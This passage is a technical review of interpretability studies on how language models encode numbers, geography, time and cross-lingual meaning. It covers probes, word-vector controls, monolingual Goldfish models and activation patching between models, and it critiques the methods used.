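The transformer scores highest when trained with Muon, but Mamba-2 scores highest with AdamW, so the transformer's lead under Muon may not mean that attention helps a model organise numbers. Changing the optimizer alters the transformer's score by 13 points, more than its gap to either Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 under Muon. The spectra of these three architectures are nearly identical under both optimizers, so the peaks alone would not reveal this effect.

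The scores are averages over three random seeds and ten splits of the numbers. If the seeds vary only the probe, retraining the models could erase small differences, such as the 3 points between the two versions of Mamba-2.

The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so it is fairer to compare it with the transformer trained with AdamW, which scored 72, than with the one trained with Muon, which scored 85. The gap is still very large. Residual connections raise the LSTM's score to 39. Some of the remaining difference may come from normalization layers, which rescale activations between steps and are present in the other three architectures but not in the original LSTM.

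Fu and colleagues also computed static word vectors from the same text using two methods, PPMI and word2vec. PPMI records how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict, while word2vec learns vectors that help predict neighbouring words. They score 27.1 and 29.3 respectively for last digits, far below the transformer but well above the LSTM. A score of 29.3 corresponds to about 36% accuracy, so simple records of which words occur together contain some information about last digits.

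### Scrambling the numbers in the training text

Data perturbation is a different kind of control. The researcher keeps the model the same and removes one kind of information from its training data. Fu and colleagues did this with a transformer trained with Muon, in four ways:

- **Separating numbers.** They divided each sequence into segments containing at most one, two or eight numbers and blocked attention between segments. The text stayed the same, but a number in one segment could not affect the model's processing of another.
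- **Shortening the context.** They split the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens.
- **Swapping numbers.** They kept the words in place but replaced a document's numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere. A sequence like 10, 20, 30 could survive, but without its original connection to the text.
- **Redrawing numbers.** They replaced every number with an independent random draw that preserved only how often each number occurs overall.

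| Training condition | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8 |
| Redrawn numbers | chance |

All these models have nearly the same peaks, including the one trained on redrawn numbers, which preserve only the frequencies. Frequencies alone can therefore produce the peaks in a transformer, but making the last digits readable requires information about where numbers occur. For example, "roughly" is more likely to appear before 50 than before 47, and neighbouring numbers also provide clues.

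Neither the LSTM nor the transformer trained on redrawn numbers learned to organise last digits, but for different reasons. The LSTM failed to do so even though its training text contained the necessary information. The transformer can learn this organisation, as the original run shows, but the redrawn text no longer contained that information.

The conditions overlap, so the individual drops are hard to interpret. Allowing only one number per segment prevents numbers from interacting, but it also shortens the context. Using 64-token windows alone causes a 13-point drop, so lost context could explain part of the 40-point drop. Fu and colleagues' conclusion that several kinds of information contribute seems sound, but the table can't show exactly how much each one adds.

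Every perturbation keeps the original number frequencies, so the experiment shows that these frequencies are sufficient for the peaks but not that they are necessary. A useful control would train a model on data in which all numbers are equally common, while preserving as much of their context as possible. If the last digits remained perfectly separable in that model, it would still have power at period 10, because perfect separation requires it.

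### Do models use the waves to add?

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these transformers on addition. The one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on text with redrawn numbers, possibly because its representations of last digits were better organised. But redrawing also removes the text's other information about numbers, such as which ones are large, and that loss could explain the difference instead.

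Zhou and colleagues tested the waves more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition until it got 99.7% of problems right, then removed particular waves from the outputs of its layers. Accuracy fell to 27.1% without the waves of period 10 or less, and to 5.9% without the longer ones.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the short waves from the attention layers, answers were usually off by less than 6. When they removed the long waves from the layers that process each token separately, answers were off by amounts like 10, 50 or 100, often with the correct last digit. The long waves therefore seem to determine the approximate size of the answer, and the short waves its last digit.

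*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trains probes on Llama to predict sine and cosine functions of the sum a + b, rather than of the inputs. The probes begin to work around layer 15, where the model combines the two numbers and starts to compute their sum.

### When addition itself produces the waves

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, but its number vectors had no peaks at the short periods. In a separate test, a small GPT-2 trained entirely from scratch got 54% of problems right, while one that started with pretrained number vectors, which were kept fixed, got 100%. They concluded that pretraining on text was crucial for this mechanism.

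Later experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that this conclusion depends on how the tokenizer divides numbers. In Zhou and colleagues' problems, every number and answer was a single token. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three.

To add 456,789 and 654,321, for example, a model has to add the last groups, 789 and 321. The result is 1,110, but the output token can hold only three digits, so the model writes 110 and carries 1. For each group i, the rule is

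c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1000. Waves whose periods divide 1000, including 2, 5 and 10, suit this calculation because they return to the same point when the sum wraps around. Models trained with either optimizer developed the same peaks, and the probe read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The operands were random, presumably without any preference for round numbers, so the peaks don't always depend on uneven frequencies.

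Fu and colleagues also trained models on single-token addition, limiting sums to at most 999 so that no sum wrapped around. The results varied with the optimizer and the random seed. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one model learned to solve new problems and another did not. The probes stayed near chance throughout, so a model can apparently learn to add without arranging numbers by their last digit.

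A further experiment changed only the tokenizer, on problems with up to six digits. The model that received numbers in groups of three digits developed the peaks and readable remainders, while the model that received most numbers as single tokens developed neither. This is good evidence that tokenization matters, but the second tokenizer needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each one appears much less often in training, which could also have hurt the model.

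### Changing the number base

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 seem natural to people who use base 10. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16 to test whether the base determines the periods.

The probes worked for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. This fits the Chinese remainder theorem. In base 10, a number's remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine its last digit, so a model can split the problem of finding that digit into two smaller ones. In base 15, the smaller problems are finding the remainders after division by 3 and 5.

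In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 16, unlike 10 and 15, can't be written as a product of two coprime factors greater than 1. That explanation is incomplete, because whether a sum is even depends only on whether the numbers being added are even, whatever the base, so a model could still benefit from a wave of period 2. It would also help to know how well the base-16 model learned to add, since if it never learned, its results aren't evidence of what addition requires.

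The base-15 result is still a clear sign that some of the familiar periods come from human notation. Chinese and Japanese group large numbers differently but also use base 10, so models trained mainly on those languages should probably have the same short periods. These experiments give no reason to expect those periods in a system trained on numbers in another base.

### Agreement on last digits but not on other remainders

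Fu and colleagues also ran their probe on eight published models. The table shows six of them, with scores for division by 10, 3 and 7. Scores slightly below zero are no better than chance.

| Model | Architecture | By 10 | By 3 | By 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | Transformer | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transformer | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | Recurrent | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
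| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Recurrent | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Transformer | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | Transformer | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

The scores for last digits are better evidence of convergence than the agreement among Štefánik and colleagues' eight transformers, because they cover recurrent models and different tokenizers. GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the numbers below 1,000, Mamba-2.8B for 877, and Llama 3 for all of them. But all these models learned from text in which people mostly write numbers in base 10.

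The results differ for division by 3, where architecture doesn't explain which models learn the remainders. The recurrent model Mamba-2.8B learns them better than GPT-2 does, but the transformer Llama 3 8B also learns them, and the larger recurrent model Falcon-Mamba-7B learns them only in part. Larger and newer models tend to do better, but they differ in too many ways to tell why.

Representations of remainders after division by 3 or 7 would be especially interesting evidence of convergence. Multiples of 10 are spread almost evenly across those remainders, so a preference for multiples of 10 can't produce such representations. However, DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in this set that scores well for division by 7.

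Fu and colleagues also tested seven of the smaller models on numbers up to 999,999, probing the middle layers at the last token of each number. The probe could read the last digit almost perfectly, but this is a fairly easy test because the last token always contains that digit. Finding the remainder after division by 7 requires the whole number, and the probe's accuracy on this was at chance for every model.

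Fu and colleagues call the similarities convergent evolution, after the way unrelated organisms can develop similar traits under similar pressures. The term suits readable last digits, which models learn from context or from multi-token addition. It fits the peaks in text-trained models less well, since those can simply reflect how often people write each number. A claim that language models "represent numbers in the same way" could refer to the peaks, the last digits or more general arithmetic structure, and each has different evidence. The last-digit result is the most useful for predicting what future models will learn, provided that those models learn from base-10 text, have single tokens for most small numbers, and use an architecture and optimizer that can exploit the context.

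## Static word vectors as a control for maps and timelines inside language models

Language models also seem to arrange places and dates in an orderly way. Researchers have treated this as stronger evidence than the number results, because a model that sorts cities by latitude and longitude seems to have learned something about the Earth as well as about text.

The best-known result comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama-2 models six sets of names, including 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates or the year each person died. They scored the probes on new names using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Across models with 7 to 70 billion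 parameters, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for world places and 0.79 to 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.22 to 0.36 for places within New York City.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" concludes that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". It also describes how a probe could succeed even if the model had no world model. Suppose a model stores only which country each place is in. The probe could learn a latitude for each country and put every French town in the middle of France, so the map would be in the probe, not the model.

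Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised this share from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right location. They call this weak evidence that the model has its own layout of places.

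### Making word vectors by counting

Static word vectors offer another test. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, made theirs from English Wikipedia with a method that closely approximates word2vec:

1. Count how often each pair of words occurs within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. This gives P_ij, the share of all pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i, the overall share of word i.
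2. Compare each count with chance, using M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)). The result is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for a pair that occurs together three times as often.
3. Give each word a vector w_i so that the dot products w_i · w_j come as close as possible to M_ij. The best vectors keep only the strongest patterns (eigenvectors) in the table M.

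Static word vectors form a lookup table with no layers, attention or context. "Paris" has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about Texas, and a multi-word name gets the average of its words' vectors. This makes the vectors a strict control for architecture, though not for the training text.

### Places and dates without a transformer

Liétard and colleagues reported in 2021 that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that earlier work was limited to a few hundred cities or to small models, but they didn't try static vectors on their own data. Barenholtz (2026) tested static vectors in *World Properties without World Models*, using the same names, train-test split and kind of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark.

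Averaged word vectors from three public collections scored 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. About a quarter of the place names reveal the location by including a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Less obvious associations also help. The vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places to words like "ucla" and "purdue".

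Llama-2 still does much better. To find out why, Barenholtz added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, so two places with the same name have separate vectors. The table covers only the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
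| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Much of the language models' advantage therefore comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors are given this information, and that both the vectors and the datasets come from Wikipedia.

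The article vectors match Pythia's R² for places, but their median error is twice as large. R² is based on squared errors, so predicting the wrong continent for a few places can lower it a lot. Pythia probably locates most places much more accurately than the article vectors do, but makes some very large mistakes.

### A map or a list of countries?

Barenholtz also tested how well country alone predicts location. A predictor that guesses the average position of each place's true country gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than Llama-2-7B's, even though the predictor has no information about where places are within a country. A similar predictor for centuries scores 1.00 on year of death, because the dates span almost 3,000 years. A high R² on these datasets therefore doesn't show that a model has a map rather than a list of countries, or a timeline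 rather than a list of centuries.

Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the language models outperform static word vectors mostly by choosing the right country or century.

This may understate how much detail Llama has. Only 3 to 4% of the variation in coordinates lies within countries, so fitting it barely reduces the error of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed what country membership predicts from Llama's activations and trained a new probe, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what static vectors predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. A good part of Llama's layout within countries therefore cannot be predicted linearly from static vectors.

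Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of American places, which Barenholtz didn't analyze, supports the same conclusion. Llama-2-7B scored 0.80 with a probe trained only on American places. But the same objection applies at the level of states, since knowing which state each place is in could produce much of that score. Static vectors might also do well on this dataset.

Leaving out whole groups is a harder test. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, every representation did worse than guessing the average position. With blocks of death years left out, R² was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors tested, including the article vectors. Context-dependent processing seems to help a little here.

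Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit without training a probe. They subtracted the average vector of a few early texts from that of a few late ones, then ranked other texts along the resulting direction. With one commercial embedding model, the ranking of State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their true order. In daily news, the method could order texts dated between the early and late examples but failed on texts dated outside that range. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the direction follows changing topics rather than an abstract notion of time. They didn't test static vectors, which might follow the same topics.

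### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same control to two claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) had found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from sentences about fear, sadness and neutral events. On sentences not used to compute the direction, the language models had an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, and the best simple word-based classifier scored 0.73. Static vectors did worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences, scoring 0.66 to 0.71, whereas all 25 models reportedly separated the two.

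In the emotion case, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) derived emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories that Claude had been told to write without ever naming the emotion. Those stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model wrote from the same prompt. Using averaged word vectors, Barenholtz identified the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about grief that never uses the word "grief" can still mention funerals, tears and empty chairs, and those words may be enough to identify the emotion.

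These results show that the ban doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. They can't be used to estimate how much better Claude would do, because Claude never processed the new stories. Both original studies also report that adding their directions to a model changes its behaviour, which can't be tested with static vectors because they have no behaviour.

### Why word counts give circles and lines

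Karkada and colleagues explain mathematically why such layouts appear in word vectors. They start by observing that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are. For example, June and July are about as closely associated as October and November. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes their association.

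Four seasons with invented numbers are enough to show what follows. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Each row of the table M is then the row above it moved along by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The strongest patterns in any table like this are waves, because shifting a wave along and adding the copies together gives another wave of the same length. The strength of the wave with k cycles per year is

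λ_k = Σ m(g) cos(2πkg/4), summed over gaps g from 0 to 3

where m(g) is the value of M for two seasons g steps apart. This gives strengths of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4 for k = 0, 1 and 2. The k = 0 wave adds the same constant, 0.71, to every season's vector. The other waves, each scaled by the square root of its strength, supply the remaining coordinates.

| Season | One cycle, cosine | One cycle, sine | Two cycles |
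|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons evenly around a circle, and the third bends the circle into a saddle. The dot products are also correct. For spring and summer, the dot product is 0.71² − 0.32², or 0.4.

The same argument applies to months. If t is the month's number, the first two coordinates of its vector are √(λ_1/6) cos(2πt/12) and √(λ_1/6) sin(2πt/12), which place the months on a circle. The later coordinates are waves of higher frequency. In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls smoothly as the gap between them grows, so the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes and the circle is the most prominent pattern.

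Years form an open curve because they don't wrap around. Their slowest wave rises from one end of history to the other, and the next one bends the line into an arch. A linear probe can recover the year from a weighted sum of these waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points, the squared error falls at least as fast as roughly 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of coordinates used. One would therefore expect Gurnee and Tegmark's probes to succeed if nearby places and dates simply occur together more often than distant ones.

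### The same shapes in a language model

The predicted circle and curve appear in Karkada and colleagues' word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer from Google. The word vectors for years have kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that the symmetry breaks down.

Context and tokenization also affect Gemma's representations. In static vectors, "May" distorts the circle of months because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when finding the circle. In Gemma, a prompt that makes the meaning clear lets the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. For American states, the researchers discarded Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

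They also tested whether the month circle depends on months appearing together. They set every month-to-month entry in M to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", occur more often with some months than with others, so erasing 144 entries hardly affects the strongest patterns. The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the months and number words were not.

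This is good evidence for the shared-data explanation of the circle. That explanation diminishes the finding less here than it did for the peaks in number vectors, because the statistics come from real seasons, which affect what people write about. A model trained on different text about the same seasons should also develop the circle.

The proof covers only word vectors, so Gemma's agreement with it does not establish that the same explanation applies to Gemma. A more direct test would be to train a language model on text with altered seasonal associations, as Fu and colleagues did with scrambled numbers. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

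### Does the language model use the map?

The static-vector results show that a readable map or timeline doesn't require a transformer. They don't settle whether a transformer uses its map, or whether that map works like a table of word associations. Testing either requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

In a small first experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of one date-sensitive neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited city representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Edits that brought the decoded coordinates closer to the city's true location made the models better at identifying its country, and edits in the opposite direction made them worse. This shows that the edited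 information affects the models' answers. But an edit that moves a city towards France on the probe's map may also strengthen a "French" feature, so the results don't distinguish a map from a list of countries.

A clear layout can also go unused in a task that seems to call for it. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. Copying the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying activations from the months question into "6+8=" often produced 14 and never a month. At the token where the model gives its answer, the circle became readable only several layers after the addition.

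A similar intervention could test the map. Lyon is about 170 km south of Dijon, also in France. A researcher could shift Lyon's activations 300 km north along the probe's latitude direction, after removing from that direction anything that predicts country or region, and then ask the model which city is further north. If the model uses a map, its answer should change from Dijon to Lyon, and its answers about distances should change to match. If it relies on lists of countries and regions, its answers should stay the same. Random shifts of the same size would show whether any change came only from disrupting the activations.

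If the answers changed, the researcher could split the latitude direction into the part that static vectors predict and the remainder, then shift Lyon along each separately. If shifting Lyon along the remainder alone also changed the answers, the model would be using geographic information that static word vectors don't supply.

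## Models trained from scratch on separate corpora in different languages

Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the month circle predicts that the circle would still appear if the training text were completely different. Testing this requires models that share no training text, which rules out comparing Pythia with Mamba.

Two English models from different developers are only slightly better, because large English corpora tend to draw on the same web pages. Different corpus names can hide this overlap. Sapienza NLP's *Minerva Tech Page* lists RedPajama v2 and CulturaX as the main sources of web text for a family of Italian and English models, and both datasets come from Common Crawl. Even with every duplicate page removed, two English corpora would still share many quotations, product descriptions and news agency reports.

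Corpora in different languages avoid most of this overlap. A German corpus and an Arabic one share almost no sentences, and each model can have a tokenizer made for its own language.

### The Goldfish models

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) released Goldfish, a set of 1,154 small transformers covering 350 languages. They trained each model on only one language but otherwise kept the training setup as similar as they could. Every model uses the GPT-2 architecture, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens built from its own language, and made ten passes through its corpus.

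Some writing systems need more bytes than others for the same content, with Khmer needing 3.91 times as many as English. Chang and colleagues adjusted for this and made corpora equivalent to 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of English, where a language had enough text. The largest size corresponds to about 200 million English tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

These models are weak. They have at most 125 million parameters and average 28% on a reading test where guessing would score 25%, so any similarity between them does not depend on advanced abilities.

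### Comparing translated sentences

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared the Goldfish models for nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. For each of the 36 language pairs, they gave both models the same sentences, translated into each model's language. They averaged each sentence's token activations into one vector, giving later tokens more weight because a token's activations in these models can reflect only the text up to that point.

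Zhou and colleagues tested the models on FLORES, a collection of about 2,000 sentences in some 200 languages, which Chang and colleagues had kept out of the training text. The models' last layers had an average CKA of 0.78. Shuffling the sentences in one language, so that each was paired with the wrong translation, lowered the average to 0.17. The gap was similar on three other collections of translated sentences.

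The detailed tables for the FLORES test don't quite match these figures, and average about 0.80 and 0.24. If the shuffled average is used as Gröger and colleagues' threshold, their rescaling gives about 0.74 for both sets of figures, so the main result holds. The differences between language pairs are less certain, because the main text gives a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, while the tables give 0.85 and 0.77.

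Zhou and colleagues argue that the gap between matched and shuffled sentence pairs can't come from surface statistics, because shuffling doesn't change those. But shuffling also breaks similarities that have little to do with meaning. A long English sentence usually has a long German translation, and both contain the same dates and figures. If the models' vectors reflect length or numerals, translations will match better than random pairs.

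A second comparison mostly removes the effect of sentence length. The researchers matched words across the two languages with an automatic aligner and compared their vectors. CKA was 0.38, much lower than for sentences, but the shuffled score was only 0.03. Numerals and punctuation could still contribute to the score. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length that contain the same numerals would be a more direct test.

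### More text and closer languages

CKA rose at every step from 5 to 1,000 megabytes of training text. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters and the others have 125 million, so model size also increases in the step from 10 to 100 megabytes.

Models matched better when their languages had similar grammar. Across the 36 pairs, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.64 with a standard measure of syntactic distance. CKA was also lower when the two models were worse at predicting text, with a correlation of −0.43. Each language appears in eight of the pairs, so the pairs are far from independent and the reported p-values overstate the certainty. Languages with similar grammar also tend to be related and to have speakers who live near each other and write about the same events. Zhou and colleagues don't try to separate these factors.

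If the agreement came only from the world the texts describe, grammar shouldn't matter much. The correlation therefore suggests that the form of the languages contributes, though the shared events could explain some of it.

### What the comparison lacks

The 36 pairs have no seed ceiling. Two English Goldfish models trained on separate halves of the English corpus would provide one, and would show how much of the gap between 0.78 and 1 comes from the change of language.

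In an earlier study, *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Conneau and colleagues trained separate BERT models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. BERT is a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They also trained a second English model on the same data from a different seed, and compared the two English models on sentences and their paraphrases, made by translating from French. Separately trained models were only slightly less similar than bilingual ones, and random networks gave the lower bound. Conneau and colleagues could also align the models with a rotation. Agreement across languages therefore appears under two training objectives, although both involve predicting words from their surroundings.

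Zhou and colleagues compared models within a language, though not models that differ only in seed. Goldfish models trained on different amounts of text matched better when they shared a language. The team also compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M and the Chinese one with Zh-Pythia-160M. The Pythia models have the same width, depth and number of attention heads as the Goldfish models but different tokenizers, corpora and training procedures. CKA was above the shuffled score at every layer but dipped in the middle of the network. CKA between the English and French Goldfish models hardly changes with depth, which suggests that some of the middle-layer agreement between Goldfish models comes from their common recipe.

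### Stray English and translated text

English passages in the other corpora could link the models. Zhou and colleagues ran a language detector on 5,000 lines from each corpus and found at most 0.1% English in the eight non-English ones. At that rate, a 1,000-megabyte corpus would contain about 1 megabyte of English, less than the smallest corpus in the study. Stray English is very unlikely to explain the result.

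A language detector can't identify translations, however, because a German article translated from English is still German. Encyclopedia entries, software manuals and religious texts exist in many languages. Some of the Goldfish sources seem to include the Bible, since Chang and colleagues dropped the languages for which it was the only text. The corpora share almost no sentences but may share some content, and neither team measured how much.

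### Rotating one model onto another

CKA measures how similar two layouts are but doesn't supply a map from one to the other. Zhou and colleagues fitted such a map, called a Procrustes rotation. Let each row of X be the English model's vector for a sentence, and the same row of Y the French model's vector for its translation. The rotation is the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

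The condition preserves all lengths and angles, so W can rotate or reflect the whole layout but can't stretch it. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the solution is W = UVᵀ.

Suppose the English model puts "cat" at (2, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), while the French model puts "chat" at (0, 2) and "chien" at (−1, 0). A quarter turn takes both English vectors exactly to their French counterparts. If "chien" were at (−3, 0) instead, the best rotation would still be a quarter turn, but "dog" would end up 2 units short of "chien".

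The researchers fitted rotations on about 4,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages and tested them on about 1,000 more. They rotated each test sentence's vector and found the vector in the other language closest to it in direction. In the last layer, that vector belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time. When the 4,000 training sentences were also candidates, it did so 77.5% of the time. Without a rotation, the figure was 0.2%, about what guessing would give.

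More flexible maps found the correct translation less often. A map that can also stretch and shift the vectors succeeded 81.4% of the time and a small neural network 80.9%, even though both produced vectors closer to the target. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these maps reduce distance but match angles less well, and the search for the translation depends on angles.

The middle layers gave the best results. With the larger set of candidates, the rotation found 98.1% of translations from English to French at layer 8 of 12, and 92.2% from English to Arabic.

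Despite these figures, the two models' vectors differ by much more than a rotation. At layer 8, the error left after rotation was 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the target vectors, which means the rotation leaves 62 to 86% of their squared length unexplained. Zhou and colleagues point out that about nine tenths of the squared error lies outside the ten directions in which the target vectors are largest, and suggest that the model may make little use of that part. Even so, picking one sentence out of 5,000 takes only about 12 bits of information, so two models can pass the test while differing in most of what their vectors contain.

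### Moving a fact from one model to another

Wang and colleagues' path patching moved internal values between two runs of one model. Zhou and colleagues used a related method, activation patching, to move them between two models, as follows:

1. Give the English model "The capital of Japan is" and save the residual stream at the last token of "Japan", after every layer.
2. Give the German model "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist", which asks for the capital of France.
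3. From a chosen layer onwards, replace the German model's activations at "Frankreich" with the saved English ones, after applying the rotation for each layer.
4. Check whether the German model now gives "Tokio" a higher probability than it did without the change.

Japan is the donor here. The researchers reused the rotations they had fitted on whole sentences, so nothing in the fitting was specific to countries or capitals. With 30 countries, there are 870 combinations of donor and target.

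Patching activations from the English model into the French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models raised the probability of the donor's capital in 66 to 85% of cases. Patching activations from the same model, which gives a ceiling, raised it in 76 to 98%. Random vectors with the same average and spread as the English activations raised it in about 50% of cases, and English activations without the rotation raised it in fewer.

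Zhou and colleagues write that patching "flips" the prediction, but their measure of success doesn't require a flip. If "Tokio" goes from 0.1% to 0.2% while "Paris" stays at 60%, the case counts as a success, though the model would still answer "Paris". They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get the best result. For English and German, the success rate was 85% with the chosen layer and 80% with a fixed one.

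With the starting layer fixed, they tried six further kinds of fact in the same two models.

| Fact | Cases | Same model | Rotated English | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
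| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

Random vectors raise the probability of the donor's continent in only 5.3% of cases, so the chance level isn't always 50%. Although 53% looks low, the result for continents is one of the strongest relative to random vectors. In the last two rows, the rotated activations do better than the supposed ceiling, probably because of noise from small samples.

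The experiment also needs a control that patches in Brazil and checks whether "Tokio" becomes more likely, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the donor. Replacing "Frankreich" with almost any other country should make "Paris" less likely and leave more probability for other capitals, including Tokyo. A rotated vector that meant only "some country" might therefore often count as a success. Random vectors don't test for this because they don't represent a country.

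### Five models from different groups

To test whether the agreement depends on the Goldfish recipe, Zhou and colleagues compared five larger models, which they describe as "sharing nothing but the objective of modelling text". The models, each with about a billion parameters, are Pythia for English, Zh-Pythia for Chinese, Tucano for Portuguese, Bielik for Polish and Minerva for Italian. CKA averaged 0.71 across the ten pairs, and 0.18 after shuffling.

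That is an overstatement, because all five are transformers, and Pythia and Zh-Pythia have the same design, with the same width, depth and number of attention heads.

At least two of the models are also not monolingual. Half of Minerva's 200 billion training tokens are English, according to Sapienza NLP's *Model Card for Minerva-1B-base-v1.0*. *Bielik v3 Small* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by replacing the tokenizer and continuing training on mostly Polish text with some English. Zhou and colleagues appear to have used this model, though they list 28 layers and *Bielik v3 Small* lists 32.

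The agreement doesn't seem to depend on the two mixed models. Without them, the three pairs among the remaining models average 0.74, against 0.18 after shuffling. Bielik has the most complicated training history of the five and matches the others least well, with scores from 0.61 to 0.67. The agreement therefore seems to hold across developers, tokenizers and scales, but the clean evidence comes from only three models, all of which use attention.

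### A theory of why languages would agree

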